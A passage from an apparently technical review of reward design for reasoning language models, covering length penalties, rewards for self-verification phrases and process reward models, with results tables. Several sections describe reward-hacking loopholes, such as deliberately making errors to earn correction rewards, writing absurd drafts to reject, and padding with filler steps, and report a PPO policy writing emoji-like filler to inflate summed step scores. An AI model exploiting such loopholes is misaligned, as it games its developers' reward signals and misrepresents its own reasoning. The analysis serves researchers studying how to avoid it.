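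GR³ avoids the problem partly by leaving out groups in which every answer gets the maximum reward. A milder version remains in groups where nearly all answers are right, because advantages sum to zero. If 15 of 16 answers are right and α is 0.33, a right answer more than about a quarter longer than average gets a negative advantage. The researchers therefore choose α by checking, early in training, that a right answer of average length almost always has an advantage of at least zero.

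On the 7B model, GR³ reached 60.1% on AIME 2024 with 7,923 tokens, compared with 57.1% and 11,079 tokens for the same training without it. It also did better on the other three mathematics benchmarks, with 32% to 65% fewer tokens. This is some of the strongest evidence that a length penalty can improve accuracy while reducing token use, because the control had the same starting model and training data. Smaller values of α made traces longer with no consistent gain in accuracy, and setting α to 1 lost much of the improvement.

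### Where length makes a difference

*To Think or Not to Think*, from September 2026, examined which questions a length reward should act on. The researchers sampled 64 responses to each GSM8K and MATH-500 question from Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and measured each response's length relative to the correct responses to the same question. On questions that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, accuracy peaked at or slightly below the average length of a correct response, and was lower for shorter and longer responses. On easier and harder questions, length made little difference to accuracy.

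Part of this result follows from arithmetic. If a model solves a question 98% of the time, its accuracy can barely vary with length, and the 4B model solved 309 of its 416 easy MATH-500 questions every time. Measuring length from the average right response also makes a peak near that average likely, because right responses cluster there by construction. The finding still matters for reward design, since a length term also affects all the other questions.

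The researchers then trained each model on MATH questions with GRPO and one of two rewards:

short reward: r = c − L/6,144

long reward: r = c + L/6,144

The limit on responses during training was 6,144 tokens. They tracked how many responses contained a final answer:

| Model | Short reward | Long reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Length fell gradually, then collapsed after about step 35. Accuracy among answered responses also fell. | Length rose to near the limit. Only about 35% of responses gave an answer. |
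| Qwen3-4B | Length fell, then rose again. Fewer responses gave an answer. | Length rose and stayed high. Fewer responses gave an answer. |
| Qwen3-8B | Length fell and stayed low, with a small late rise. | Length rose to near the limit. Only about 40% of responses gave an answer. |

In the 4B run, a reward for brevity eventually made the average response longer. Right responses kept getting shorter, but wrong ones stayed long and pulled the average up. The researchers suspect that continued compression damaged the model's ability to complete a solution, so it produced incoherent text on more and more questions. Their version of GRPO divides by response length, which may have contributed by weakening the per-token penalty on long wrong responses. A developer tracking only average length would have seen an early drop followed by an unexplained rise, while tracking right and wrong responses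 separately shows that the wrong ones caused the rise.

Under the long reward, accuracy among answered responses barely changed, so the loss came mostly from responses that reached the length limit before answering. The STILL-3 experiments did not settle where the loss came from. But the responses that still finish are probably on easier questions, so the reasoning could have become somewhat worse even though accuracy among them held steady.

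Late in these runs, responses became more repetitive as well as longer. The researchers measured repetition as the share of sentences containing phrases typical of looping. That share rose between steps 1–15 and steps 31–45, and more so on questions where responses had lengthened more. The researchers chose the phrases by reading responses from the unstable stretches of training, which biases the measure towards finding more loops there. But Yeo and colleagues saw the same behaviour with their cosine reward, so repetition probably did increase.

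With the long reward, changes in accuracy clustered around zero on questions that the starting model solved at most 25% of the time. This gives little support to the hope that longer traces would produce first successes on questions a model can't solve. However, the reward had no cap below the token limit and no repetition penalty, so the result doesn't test the best version of the idea.

With the short reward, responses to many questions in the 25% to 50% range became both shorter and more accurate than the untrained model's. Training on correctness alone also shortened responses and raised accuracy, so the short reward can't explain all of the improvement.

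### Choosing the sign for each question

The method proposed in *To Think or Not to Think*, called CARE, lets each group decide whether to reward or penalise length. It sorts the 16 responses to a question by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter eight with that of the longer eight. The reward is

r = c + d × L/6,144

where d is −1 if the shorter half is more accurate, +1 if the longer half is, and 0 if they tie. If six of the shorter eight are right and three of the longer eight, d is −1 and the group is trained towards brevity.

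When all 16 responses are right, or all 16 are wrong, the two halves are equally accurate and the length term disappears. Under GRPO, an ordinary length term would determine the whole update in those groups. Removing it there may explain the method's success better than the choice of sign does. A fixed penalty applied only to groups with both right and wrong answers would test that, but the main comparisons don't include one.

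Average results on AIME 2025, AIME 2026, the HMMT 2026 competition and MATH-500 were:

| Model | Untrained | Correctness alone | ALP | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40.1%, 11,586 tokens | 41.2%, 9,049 tokens | 42.3%, 9,862 tokens | 43.8%, 8,154 tokens |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.7%, 11,078 tokens | 54.8%, 7,767 tokens | 54.9%, 7,389 tokens | 57.4%, 6,907 tokens |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.9%, 11,200 tokens | 58.6%, 8,371 tokens | 58.8%, 8,292 tokens | 59.6%, 7,707 tokens |

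The study's headline 37% cut in tokens is relative to the untrained 4B model. Compared with training on correctness alone, CARE uses 8% to 11% fewer tokens, and scores 2.6 points higher on the two smaller models and 1.0 point higher on the largest. Training on correctness alone also implicitly penalised length, because any response that reached 6,144 tokens without an answer scored zero. The untrained models average about 13,000 tokens on AIME, so this limit probably explains much of the shortening.

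The sign is also noisy. The researchers recomputed it from random subsets of each group of 16 responses. When the full group gave a nonzero sign, subsets of eight agreed with it about 74% of the time and subsets of four only about half the time. A single correct answer can determine the sign, and the length term then applies at full strength. Weighting the term by the size of the accuracy gap, which should have reduced this problem, gave slightly lower average accuracy and longer responses.

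### A better centre and a wider spread

In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained many versions of three small models, varying the type and strength of the length penalty and otherwise keeping each model's set-up fixed. In most cases, accuracy rose with average length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, the best penalised version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens, while the version with no penalty scored 19.5% with over 12,000.

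They ruled out two simple explanations using the 1.5B distilled model. Heavily penalised models process fewer tokens in training, but they still did worse with the same computing time as the others. The pattern also remained with an evaluation limit of 64,000 tokens instead of 32,000, so the longest responses weren't just running out of room.

Accuracy can fall with length because the model's most common answer is wrong more often, or because more of its responses differ from that answer. Nohara and colleagues measured the first effect with mode accuracy, the share of questions on which the most common answer is right, and the second with mode leakage, the average share of responses that give some other answer.

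A made-up example with two questions and ten responses to each shows how they can diverge:

| Model | Question 1 | Question 2 | Accuracy | Mode accuracy | Mode leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short traces | 9 right | 2 right, 6 sharing one wrong answer | 55% | 50% | 25% |
| Long traces | 6 right | 4 right, the rest all different | 50% | 100% | 50% |

The model with long traces is less reliable on any single attempt, but its most common answer is right on both questions. Nohara and colleagues found the same pattern in practice. As traces grew, leakage rose, but mode accuracy also kept rising, even where ordinary accuracy had levelled off or begun to fall. Very short traces often had high leakage too, but their mode accuracy was low because the model hadn't settled on an answer.

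The best length therefore depends on how people will use the model. Someone who takes a single response should prefer the intermediate length, but longer traces may work better for a majority vote over many responses, if the user has the compute for them. A developer who tunes a length penalty on single-response accuracy could make majority voting less accurate.

Accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length, but not always. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the mathematics benchmarks, it rose with length across the whole range for two of the three models, from 27.4% to 35.6% on Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% on Qwen3-4B-Base. Nohara and colleagues suggest that these models hadn't yet reached the length at which scatter dominates. For Qwen3-1.7B, the version trained with no penalty also matched or slightly beat the best penalised version on the other benchmarks. Where there is an intermediate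 peak, the penalty strength needed to reach it differs between models and methods.

### Penalising some steps more than others

All the penalties so far treat a trace as a single block. SWAP, the method of Li, Li and colleagues' paper on stepwise penalties, tries to remove only the unhelpful parts. It cuts a trace into steps of about 350 tokens and measures how much each step raises the model's probability of giving the known right answer. If a right response is longer than the median right response to the question, SWAP computes a total penalty:

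P = (L − median) / median

If the median length is 4,000 tokens, a response of 6,000 tokens gets a penalty of 0.5. SWAP divides this penalty among the response's steps, with the largest share going to those that contributed least to the answer. It also rewards steps that raise the probability to a new high.

The researchers compared several versions on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, averaging over five mathematics benchmarks:

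| Version | MATH-500 | Average accuracy | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 83.4% | 47.7% | 9,775 |
| Correctness with one penalty for the whole trace | 79.5% | 48.6% | 4,251 |
| Correctness and step rewards, no length penalty | 85.7% | 52.5% | 5,726 |
| The same, with the penalty spread evenly over steps | 86.4% | 53.4% | 4,676 |
| SWAP | 86.5% | 53.4% | 3,486 |

The single penalty made traces 56% shorter and lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 3.9 points, but average accuracy rose by 0.9 points, mainly because of gains on AIME 2024 and OlympiadBench. Li and colleagues present the MATH-500 drop as a sign that penalising whole traces cuts out essential steps, but the drop was again on an easier benchmark. The table has no result for training on correctness alone, so it is hard to say how much the single penalty reduced accuracy overall.

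Most of SWAP's advantage in accuracy seems to come from the step rewards, since the version with no length penalty already reached 52.5%. Directing the penalty at weak steps instead of spreading it evenly didn't raise average accuracy, but it saved another 25% of tokens.

A reasoning step that doesn't make the right answer more likely may still show a reader what the model considered. *Length Penalties Make Chain-of-Thought Less Monitorable* raises the general concern that shorter traces give people less to check when they oversee a model.

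### Shortening first, recovering later

A length penalty can look harmful if the model is evaluated too early in training. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, used about 200,000 GPU hours to compare ways of shortening traces, mostly on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Every method they plotted went through two stages. Length first dropped quickly, from about 6,000 tokens to 2,000 on the training questions, then stayed roughly flat while accuracy improved or recovered. With the Laser reward, accuracy at a generous 32,000-token limit fell during the first stage and came back during the second.

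Accuracy doesn't always recover. The Kimi k1.5 reward did best when Wu and colleagues allowed only 2,000 tokens per answer, but performance collapsed at 32,000. They therefore recommend testing penalties at several limits between those two.

The choice of training questions also mattered. With a hard limit of 4,000 tokens, response length collapsed and accuracy fell when the model trained only on questions it solved at most half the time. Training only on easier questions was stable, and accuracy on AIME 2025 was about as good as with the full set. A simple explanation is that right answers to hard questions are often longer than 4,000 tokens and count as failures under the limit, so the few remaining successes are short. Wu and colleagues instead say that the length penalty on wrong responses dominates when right ones are rare, but their formula has no such penalty, because it gives every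 wrong response zero whatever its length.

They also tested which responses the update needs, by leaving some kinds out:

- Leaving out all wrong responses made the model abandon reasoning after about 400 steps. The only contrast left was between short right answers and long right answers, so the model learned to be short.
- Leaving out right answers over the limit, instead of scoring them zero, gave higher accuracy and somewhat longer responses.
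- Leaving out everything over the limit made responses grow past it after about 200 steps, and almost all of these long responses were wrong.

Nohara and colleagues ran into the last problem with another method, GFPO, which trains on only the shortest responses in each group. They kept the shortest 8 of 16 responses and expected shorter traces, but the traces grew. They suspect the model never learned to avoid long failures because the filter had removed them from the training data.

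In Wu and colleagues' comparison, the best trade-off came from stopping generation at 4,000 tokens during training, instead of letting responses run to 16,000 and penalising the long ones. Both methods reward about the same set of answers, but with the earlier stop, failures average under 4,000 tokens instead of about 6,000. Right and wrong responses therefore differ less in length, so training gives the model less incentive to be brief for its own sake.

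## Rewarding self-verification phrases

Suppose a model incorrectly gets 12 when solving an equation, then writes "Wait, let me verify. Yes, 12 is correct." The trace contains a self-verification phrase but no check. If the model instead substitutes 12 into the equation and gets 31 where it should get 29, it has checked the answer, whether or not it writes "wait". If it then finds the right answer, it has also corrected the error.

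A reward can target the phrase, the check or the correction, and they differ a lot in how easy they are to measure:

- **Phrases:** a program can count them, usually per response or per 1,000 tokens.
- **Checks:** a person or another model has to read the text after the phrase. Model judges can get this badly wrong, as one of the judges in Kou and colleagues' study did.
- **Corrections:** the developer needs an answer key and a record of every answer the model proposed along the way. Right answers that became wrong have to count too.

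### How often a recheck changes the answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured corrections in 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five mathematics benchmarks. A separate language model marked every line in each trace that gave a candidate answer, which didn't require it to solve the question. Human reviewers accepted 94% of the 426 candidates it marked in a sample of 100 traces.

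Kang and colleagues call the text between one candidate answer and the next a reflection. They sorted reflections by what happened to the answer:

| Answer before | Answer after | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Confirms |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | Confirms |
| Wrong | Right | Corrects |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | Changes without correcting |
| Right | Wrong | Breaks |

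More than 90% of reflections confirmed the existing answer. Corrections usually made up less than 2%.

These percentages make rechecking look worse than it is, because many first answers are right and leave nothing to correct. Comparing the accuracy of the first answer with that of the final answer is more informative. Depending on the model, the text after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

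They also trained a small detector to stop Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer. Average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, and token use fell by 29.9%. Some of the accuracy loss may come from the detector stopping the model in the wrong place. If all of it came from the missing rechecks, those rechecks had been correcting about a fifth of the wrong first answers. That would make them worth keeping when accuracy matters more than token use.

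Rechecks used a larger share of the tokens on easier questions and improved accuracy less. Stopping early on MATH-500 saved 49.4% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 3.0 points, while on AIME 2025 it saved 23.2% and lowered accuracy by 5.8 points. Across the eight models, traces contained more rechecks on the easier benchmarks, where there was less to correct, than on the harder ones.

This method can't detect checks that happen before the first candidate answer. If a model catches an arithmetic error halfway through a solution, the correction counts towards its first answer. The results therefore apply to rechecking a finished answer, not to self-checking in general.

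### What models learn from traces with more rechecking

Models trained on traces full of rechecks do better, which is puzzling because rechecks fix so few answers. To investigate, Kang and colleagues varied the amount of rechecking in fine-tuning data. They took correct traces in which the right answer appeared more than six times as a candidate. They cut each trace after its first, second, and so on up to its sixth candidate, and had the model that wrote the trace finish the response from there. They trimmed the six resulting datasets to 28 million tokens each. Because traces cut at the sixth candidate were longer, that dataset covered only 3,405 questions, compared with 6,754 for traces cut at the first.

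They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each dataset. With traces from Qwen3-8B, cutting at the sixth candidate gave an average accuracy 4.05 points higher than cutting at the first, even though that dataset had fewer questions. More accurate first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain. Rechecks accounted for only 0.3 points, although the models used an average of 5,636 more tokens per response on them.

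Kang and colleagues suggest that traces with more rechecking show the model several ways to solve the same question. They didn't test this explanation, but another of their experiments makes it less likely that the models were learning to correct themselves. For about 6,000 questions, they found one trace that corrected a wrong answer and one that only confirmed a right answer. They then varied the share of correcting traces in the training data from 0% to 100%:

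| Share of correcting traces | Llama: accuracy | Llama: wrong answer corrected next | Qwen: accuracy | Qwen: wrong answer corrected next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.9% | 5.0% | 44.1% | 4.1% |
| 50% | 27.3% | 5.8% | 43.1% | 4.5% |
| 100% | 26.6% | 5.3% | 44.1% | 3.6% |

Examples of successful correction made the models no better at correcting.

Kang and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared two open models before and after reinforcement learning. In MiroMind-M1-RL-7B, first answers accounted for 7.7 points of the improvement and rechecks accounted for 0.1. In the 32B version, the figures were 4.6 and 0.3 points.

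This evidence gives little support for rewarding self-verification phrases. The fine-tuned models learned from text in which a stronger model repeatedly worked towards the right answer. A reward for phrases provides no such text, so it can only reinforce what the model already writes. The easiest way for the model to earn that reward is to write the phrase alone.

### When an imperfect check helps

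A check can be unreliable and still be useful, but it has to repair more answers than it breaks. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers that rechecking makes right, and b the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Final accuracy is then

a(1 − b) + (1 − a)r

Rechecking raises accuracy when (1 − a)r is greater than ab, or equivalently when

r / b > a / (1 − a)

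If half the first answers are right, rechecking raises accuracy when it is more likely to fix a wrong answer than to break a right one. At 80% initial accuracy, it has to be more than four times as likely, and at 95%, more than 19 times. The same rechecking habit can therefore help on AIME and hurt on grade-school arithmetic, where more of the first answers are right.

The condition is much easier to meet if rejecting an answer leads to a genuinely fresh attempt. Suppose the check rejects wrong answers with probability s and right answers with probability f, and a new attempt succeeds with the same probability a as the first. Then r = s × a and b = f × (1 − a), and the condition reduces to

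s > f

In that case a check helps at any level of accuracy, as long as it rejects wrong answers more often than right ones. OLMo-3 wrote "wait" much more often after inserted errors than after correct steps, so it would easily meet this condition if that behaviour carried over to whole answers.

In practice, a second attempt is seldom independent of the first, because the model still has its wrong answer in the context and the questions it got wrong are mostly hard for it. The models in the table above answered between a quarter and a half of the questions correctly, but after a wrong candidate answer, the next answer was right only about 4% to 6% of the time.

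Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, provide another example. They took answers to AIME 2024 from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which had 7 of the 30 questions right, and asked other models to critique and correct them. Converted from percentages to questions, the results were:

| Model writing the critique | Repaired | Broken | Right afterwards |
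|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| The same, fine-tuned on its own successful critiques | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| The same, then trained with a reflection reward | 9 | 1 | 15 |

Training clearly improved the critiques, but R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and its fully trained version both did worse when they started from another model's answer than when they solved the questions from scratch. From scratch, the original averaged 55.6%, or about 17 of 30 questions, and the trained version averaged 63.1%, or about 19. The test is small and the models weren't correcting their own answers, so it's only indirect evidence about self-correction.

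More rechecking can also cause harm. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *REIN*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to go through one, two or three cycles of reflection and correction before answering. The model could also say that it didn't know. On GSM8K, this gave:

| Cycles | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong drafts judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 8.8% | 6.2% | 11% |
| 2 | 80.4% | 9.9% | 9.7% | 8% |
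| 3 | 77.9% | 10.5% | 11.6% | 6% |

With more cycles, the model approved fewer of its wrong drafts, but it also gave fewer right answers and more wrong ones, even though it abstained more often. Counting only the approved wrong drafts would make this look like progress. Huang and colleagues call it overcorrection. The condition above would predict it on an easy benchmark, since at 85% accuracy the chance of repairing a wrong answer has to be almost six times the chance of breaking a right one for revision not to lower accuracy.

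### The STILL-3 keyword reward

Chen and colleagues tried rewarding the words themselves, in the same set of experiments as their length reward. They call it a reward for reasoning actions:

R = min(A, 20)/20 + 1 if the answer is right

R = min(A, 20)/20 − 1 if the answer is wrong

A is the total number of times "however", "but", "wait", "verify" and "alternatively" appear in the response. The cap of 20 was meant to stop the model from learning only to produce these keywords.

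| Keywords | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 20 or more | 2.0 | 0.0 |

A right answer with no keywords gets 1 and a wrong answer with 20 keywords gets 0, so right answers always score higher than wrong ones. As with the length reward, this doesn't help under GRPO when every answer to a question is wrong, because the update reinforces the wrong answers with the most keywords, however small the weight on the keyword term.

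The list is also a loose measure of checking. "But" and "however" are ordinary connecting words, and "alternatively" usually introduces a different approach. A response could earn the full bonus by using "but" 20 times without checking anything.

Even so, this was the only one of Chen and colleagues' methods for encouraging longer reasoning that didn't reduce accuracy. They attribute this to rewarding reasoning actions instead of length, but the cap explains it at least as well. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B writes "wait" about 3.25 times per 1,000 tokens, so that word alone would bring it to the cap after about 6,200 tokens. If the model in this experiment wrote in a similar way, many of its responses already received the full bonus, so the reward could change little. The length reward, by contrast, kept rising up to the context limit.

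The result shows that a capped keyword reward can be harmless, at least in one experiment. We can't conclude that the reward improved self-verification, because Chen and colleagues don't report how often the five words appeared under it, whether checks followed them, or how many answers the checks corrected.

As a simple control, the developer could give the same capped bonus for five neutral words, such as "therefore" and "next", that are about as common in the starting model's traces as the original ones. If accuracy came out the same, the meaning of the original keywords would have made no difference to it.

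### Paying for reflections that raise the likelihood of a good answer

Later designs try to pay for a check only when it does something. Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *OPERA*, apply this to creative writing, where there is no single right answer but the developer does have a reference text for each prompt. After each reasoning step, they measure the log-probability that the model gives to the reference text. A step counts as a productive reflection if it contains a phrase such as "wait", "but" or "let me think" and the log-probability goes up. With n productive reflections, the reward is

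R = 0.7 × tanh(n/2) + 0.3 × rank

The tanh function rises steeply at first and then flattens below 1. One productive reflection gives 0.46, two give 0.76 and four give 0.96, so further reflections add little. A response's rank is the share of other responses to the same prompt that make the reference text less likely than it does.

This improves on counting words, since a "wait" that doesn't raise the likelihood earns nothing. But the formula doesn't account for how much the likelihood rises, and it never subtracts for a fall. Suppose the log-probability falls from −200 to −205 in an ordinary step, returns to −200 in a step that begins with "Wait", and repeats this cycle three more times. The trace has made no progress, but the formula counts four productive reflections and gives it 0.67 even if it ranks last in its group. A response that ranks first without using any of the phrases earns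 0.30. Adding up the rises and falls instead of counting only the rises would close this loophole.

Jiang and colleagues tested each part of the reward on Qwen3-8B, starting from a model they had fine-tuned on reflective traces:

| Training | HelloBench completion | HelloBench generation | Creative Writing V3 | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned start | 38.70 | 41.96 | 71.92 | 76.63 |
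| Reflection reward only | 33.69 | 46.60 | 68.56 | 77.01 |
| Rank reward only | 38.92 | 41.63 | 71.29 | 77.15 |
| Both | 38.91 | 49.79 | 72.89 | 78.19 |

On its own, the reflection reward left the model worse than its starting point on two of the four benchmarks. Jiang and colleagues think it encouraged overthinking that didn't improve the final text. The combination did best on three benchmarks and effectively tied on the fourth, but the evidence is noisy because language models scored the outputs and the standard deviations on HelloBench generation are around 10 points. Training also lasted only 26 steps, which gave the model little time to learn to exploit the loophole.

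### Grading the quality of reflections

Wang and colleagues' method, RLERR, uses a strong language model such as GPT-4o to read the whole trace and score its reflections from 0 to 10. Under the five scoring principles, a reflection should assess the previous step truthfully, propose a fix, identify exactly where the error is, check it rigorously, and add new information.

Truthfulness takes priority, so a trace that marks a correct step as wrong or a wrong step as correct scores at most 2. A trace scores 3 to 5 if it includes "Let me check" but repeats the same faulty logic, 6 to 8 if it finds and fixes an error, and 9 or 10 if it verifies the answer by a different method or breaks out of a loop.

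On R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, average accuracy across four benchmarks rose from 58.5% to 61.7% after fine-tuning on the model's own critiques, and to 65.1% after RLERR. The 7B results don't include a reinforcement learning run with only the correctness reward, so the last 3.4 points may come as much from reinforcement learning in general as from grading the reflections.

Wang and colleagues tested the correctness and reflection rewards separately and together on a 1.5B model. On AIME 2024, scores levelled off at around 42% to 44% with either reward alone and peaked near 49% with both. However, in their main results they report only 44.2% for their RLERR model. The 49% peak probably exaggerates the advantage of combining the rewards, because it comes from a noisy curve on 30 questions. They also don't say how they weighted the two rewards, and their written training objective contains only the judge's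 score.

They present a second measure, the Effective Reflection Ratio, as evidence of better reflection. It is the share of all reflection keywords that appear in correct answers, and it rose from 0.26 to 0.50 for the 7B model on AIME 2024. But it counts every keyword in a correct answer as effective. If all responses contained the same number of keywords, the ratio would equal accuracy.

Higher accuracy explains only part of this rise in the ratio. If the balance of keywords between right and wrong answers had stayed the same, the increase in accuracy from 55.6% to 63.1% would have raised the ratio to only about 0.32. The rest of the rise came from keywords becoming less concentrated in wrong answers, which could be due to better checking or to wrong answers getting shorter.

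The scoring scale also has a loophole. A trace that makes a simple mistake and then fixes it fits the description for 6 to 8, but a trace with no mistakes and a brief check has no obvious way to score that high unless it also solves the problem by a second method. The model could therefore score higher by making small mistakes on purpose and then correcting them.

### Rewarding accurate judgement of a draft

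REIN, the method from Huang and colleagues, makes the model write its reasoning first, then a reflection, then a final answer. The reflection has to judge the draft answer that the reasoning reached. It earns

- +1 for accepting a right draft, or for rejecting or doubting a wrong one
- −1 for a judgement that doesn't match
- 0 if it gives no clear verdict

This reward has a weight of 2, compared with 8 for a correct final answer. The model also earns rewards for following the format and for saying "I don't know" when none of its 16 sampled responses is correct.

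In the version without the "I don't know" reward, the judgement reward cut the share of wrong drafts that Qwen2.5-7B endorsed on GSM8K from 28% to 19%. Accuracy rose only from 84.6% to 85.2%. So the model got better at recognising its mistakes, which the reward directly trained, but that hardly helped it fix them. Better judgement is still useful to someone who can send doubtful answers to a person or a stronger model.

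A model can also make its drafts easy to judge. If it is 60% sure that an honest draft is correct, accepting that draft earns 2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4 on average. If it writes an absurd draft and rejects it, it earns the full 2 and can still give its best answer at the end. Tracking the accuracy of drafts separately from that of final answers would reveal this behavior.

### Why rewards for correction invite mistakes

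Rewarding a model for fixing mistakes gives it an incentive to make mistakes it can then fix. Planting an error, lowering the likelihood and writing an absurd draft are all ways of doing this.

This incentive is hard to remove without also removing the reward for checking. Suppose a right final answer earns 1, and correcting a wrong first answer earns an extra 0.5. A trace that is right throughout earns 1, while one that starts wrong and recovers earns 1.5. Giving the extra 0.5 to traces that were right from the start would close this gap, but every right final answer would then earn 1.5 and every wrong one 0, which is just a larger outcome reward. Under GRPO, the larger size makes no difference because rewards are normalized within each group.

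The incentive may not matter if training ends before the model learns to exploit it, and there is some evidence that rewarding correction can help. Huang and colleagues compared their method with S²R, which explicitly rewards self-verification and self-correction. Average accuracy on two mathematics and two commonsense benchmarks was:

| Starting model | Plain GRPO | S²R | REIN |
|---|---|---|---|
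| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.7% | 74.1% | 71.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.4% | 74.2% | 71.9% |

S²R beat plain GRPO by more than three points on both models. It was also more accurate overall than REIN, which declines to answer about a tenth of the questions. The comparison doesn't isolate which part of S²R produced the gain, and its Qwen model still judged 31% of its wrong drafts correct. But the result is a reason not to dismiss these rewards because of a loophole that no one has yet shown a model using.

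A developer who rewards self-verification phrases should record the first and final answers in every trace, and compare the repair rate r and the break rate b with those of a control model trained on correctness alone. If first-answer accuracy falls while the repair rate rises, that would be a clear warning that the model is producing errors in order to correct them.

### Reflective phrases that increased without a reward

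In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) found that reflective phrases became more common during training without being rewarded. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Conditional Reward Modeling, in which a learned grader estimates how likely each step is to take the solution off course, given that the earlier steps were sound. The frequency of phrases such as "rethink" and "let's check" per 1,000 tokens rose steadily, as did accuracy on MATH-500. In runs with two other step graders, the phrases hardly increased and accuracy collapsed.

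Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that their grader encourages more meaningful reasoning. That is possible, but two measures rising together during a training run don't show that one caused the other. The failed runs are also a weak comparison because their responses had filled up with repeated text, which would lower any count per 1,000 tokens.

The increase also conflicts with Kou and colleagues' experiments on Qwen2.5-Math models, where "wait" stayed almost absent and "let me check" didn't replace it. Different phrase lists or different rewards could explain the disagreement, since Kou and colleagues didn't use a step grader.

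Because the reward contained no term for these phrases, their increase is at least some evidence of how training changed the model's writing. A keyword reward would be expected to produce the same increase whether or not the model had learned to check anything. To find out what effect the extra phrases had, Zhang and colleagues could apply the candidate-answer method from *First Try Matters* to checkpoints from their run. If the run followed the pattern of the MiroMind models, nearly all the improvement would be in the first answer.

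## Rewarding steps that a grader model scores as correct

A process reward model (PRM) is a separate model that scores each step of a solution. It is a more direct attempt to reward good reasoning than a reward for phrases, which ignores whether the reasoning around them is right. Step scores can show where a 10,000-token trace went wrong, while an outcome reward gives the whole trace one number. They can also distinguish between failed attempts at a question the policy never solves. Correctness alone gives GRPO no learning signal on such a question, because every attempt gets the same reward.

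Step scores are only a correlate of a correct final answer. To train on them, the developer has to choose how to combine them into a reward. Many of the problems in published experiments came from that choice, and a more accurate grader wouldn't have prevented them.

### How a PRM learns to score steps

A PRM learns from solutions with a label on every step. People can write the labels, but this is expensive. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) reports that PRM800K, the most widely used dataset of this kind, needed 800,000 human labels to cover 12,000 problems.

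Developers can also estimate step labels automatically by cutting a solution after a given step, having a model complete it several times, and counting how many completions reach the known answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes the usual rule, which sets the step's label to the share of completions that succeed. If six of eight succeed, the label is 0.75. A looser rule labels the step correct if any completion succeeds.

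The PRM then learns to give each step a score r, between 0 and 1, that matches its label y. The loss for one step is

−[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

For a step with a label of 1, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. Some PRMs are generative, meaning they write their judgement of each step as text, sometimes after writing out a check of the step.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, that human labels record whether a step is correct, while automatic labels estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from that point. A wrong step can therefore get an automatic label above zero because some completions correct the mistake, and a correct step in a very hard problem can get zero.

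Neither kind of label reliably penalizes useless steps. Restating the problem, for example, is correct and barely changes the chance of success. Even a PRM that reproduced its labels perfectly would give filler a good score whenever the preceding work was good.

### Choosing among finished answers

PRMs are good at picking one answer from many. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to choose among 1,024 answers that a 7B DeepSeek model wrote for each MATH question. The chosen answers were right 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote and 42.4% for a single answer.

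Step scores also tend to work better here than scores for whole solutions. Liu and colleagues list six comparisons in which both kinds of grader chose among finished answers. The grader that scores steps, the PRM, did better in all six, by 0.7 to 5.8 points. The largest gap came from choosing among 1,860 GPT-4 solutions to each MATH problem, and the smallest came from grade-school problems.

When the grader is used only to select among solutions, the model writing them hasn't been trained against it. Most of the model's steps are ordinary attempts to solve the problem, so a low score often indicates a real error. Solutions made of filler are rare, and selection, unlike training, can't make the model write more of them.

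### The same scores, combined differently

Suppose a perfect grader gives 1 to every right step and 0 to every wrong one. The reward still depends heavily on how the developer combines the scores:

| Response | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps, 8 of them right | 8 | 0.80 | 0 |
| The same, with 20 trivial right steps added | 28 | 0.93 | 0 |
| 10 steps, all right | 10 | 1.00 | 1 |
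| One harmless sentence | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |

The grader makes no mistakes in any of these cases, but summing its step scores rewards the padded wrong solution almost three times as much as the fully correct one. With an average, padding removes most of the penalty for the two errors. With either the average or the minimum, a single harmless sentence earns the same reward as a complete solution.

### Adding the scores up

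Reinforcement learning normally adds up rewards over time, so summing the step scores was the natural first choice. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that measured the over-optimisation curve, tried this on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. A correct answer earned 5 points and each step earned its PRM score, so six filler steps scoring 0.9 each earned 5.4 points, more than a correct answer.

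The policy wrote more and more short steps that did nothing to solve the problem, and eventually wrote steps of a single word or an emoji. In one example, about the tenth term of a number sequence, the early steps "Understand pattern" and "Solve" scored above 0.9, though they contain no mathematics. The later filler scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but every positive score added to the total, which reached 146.

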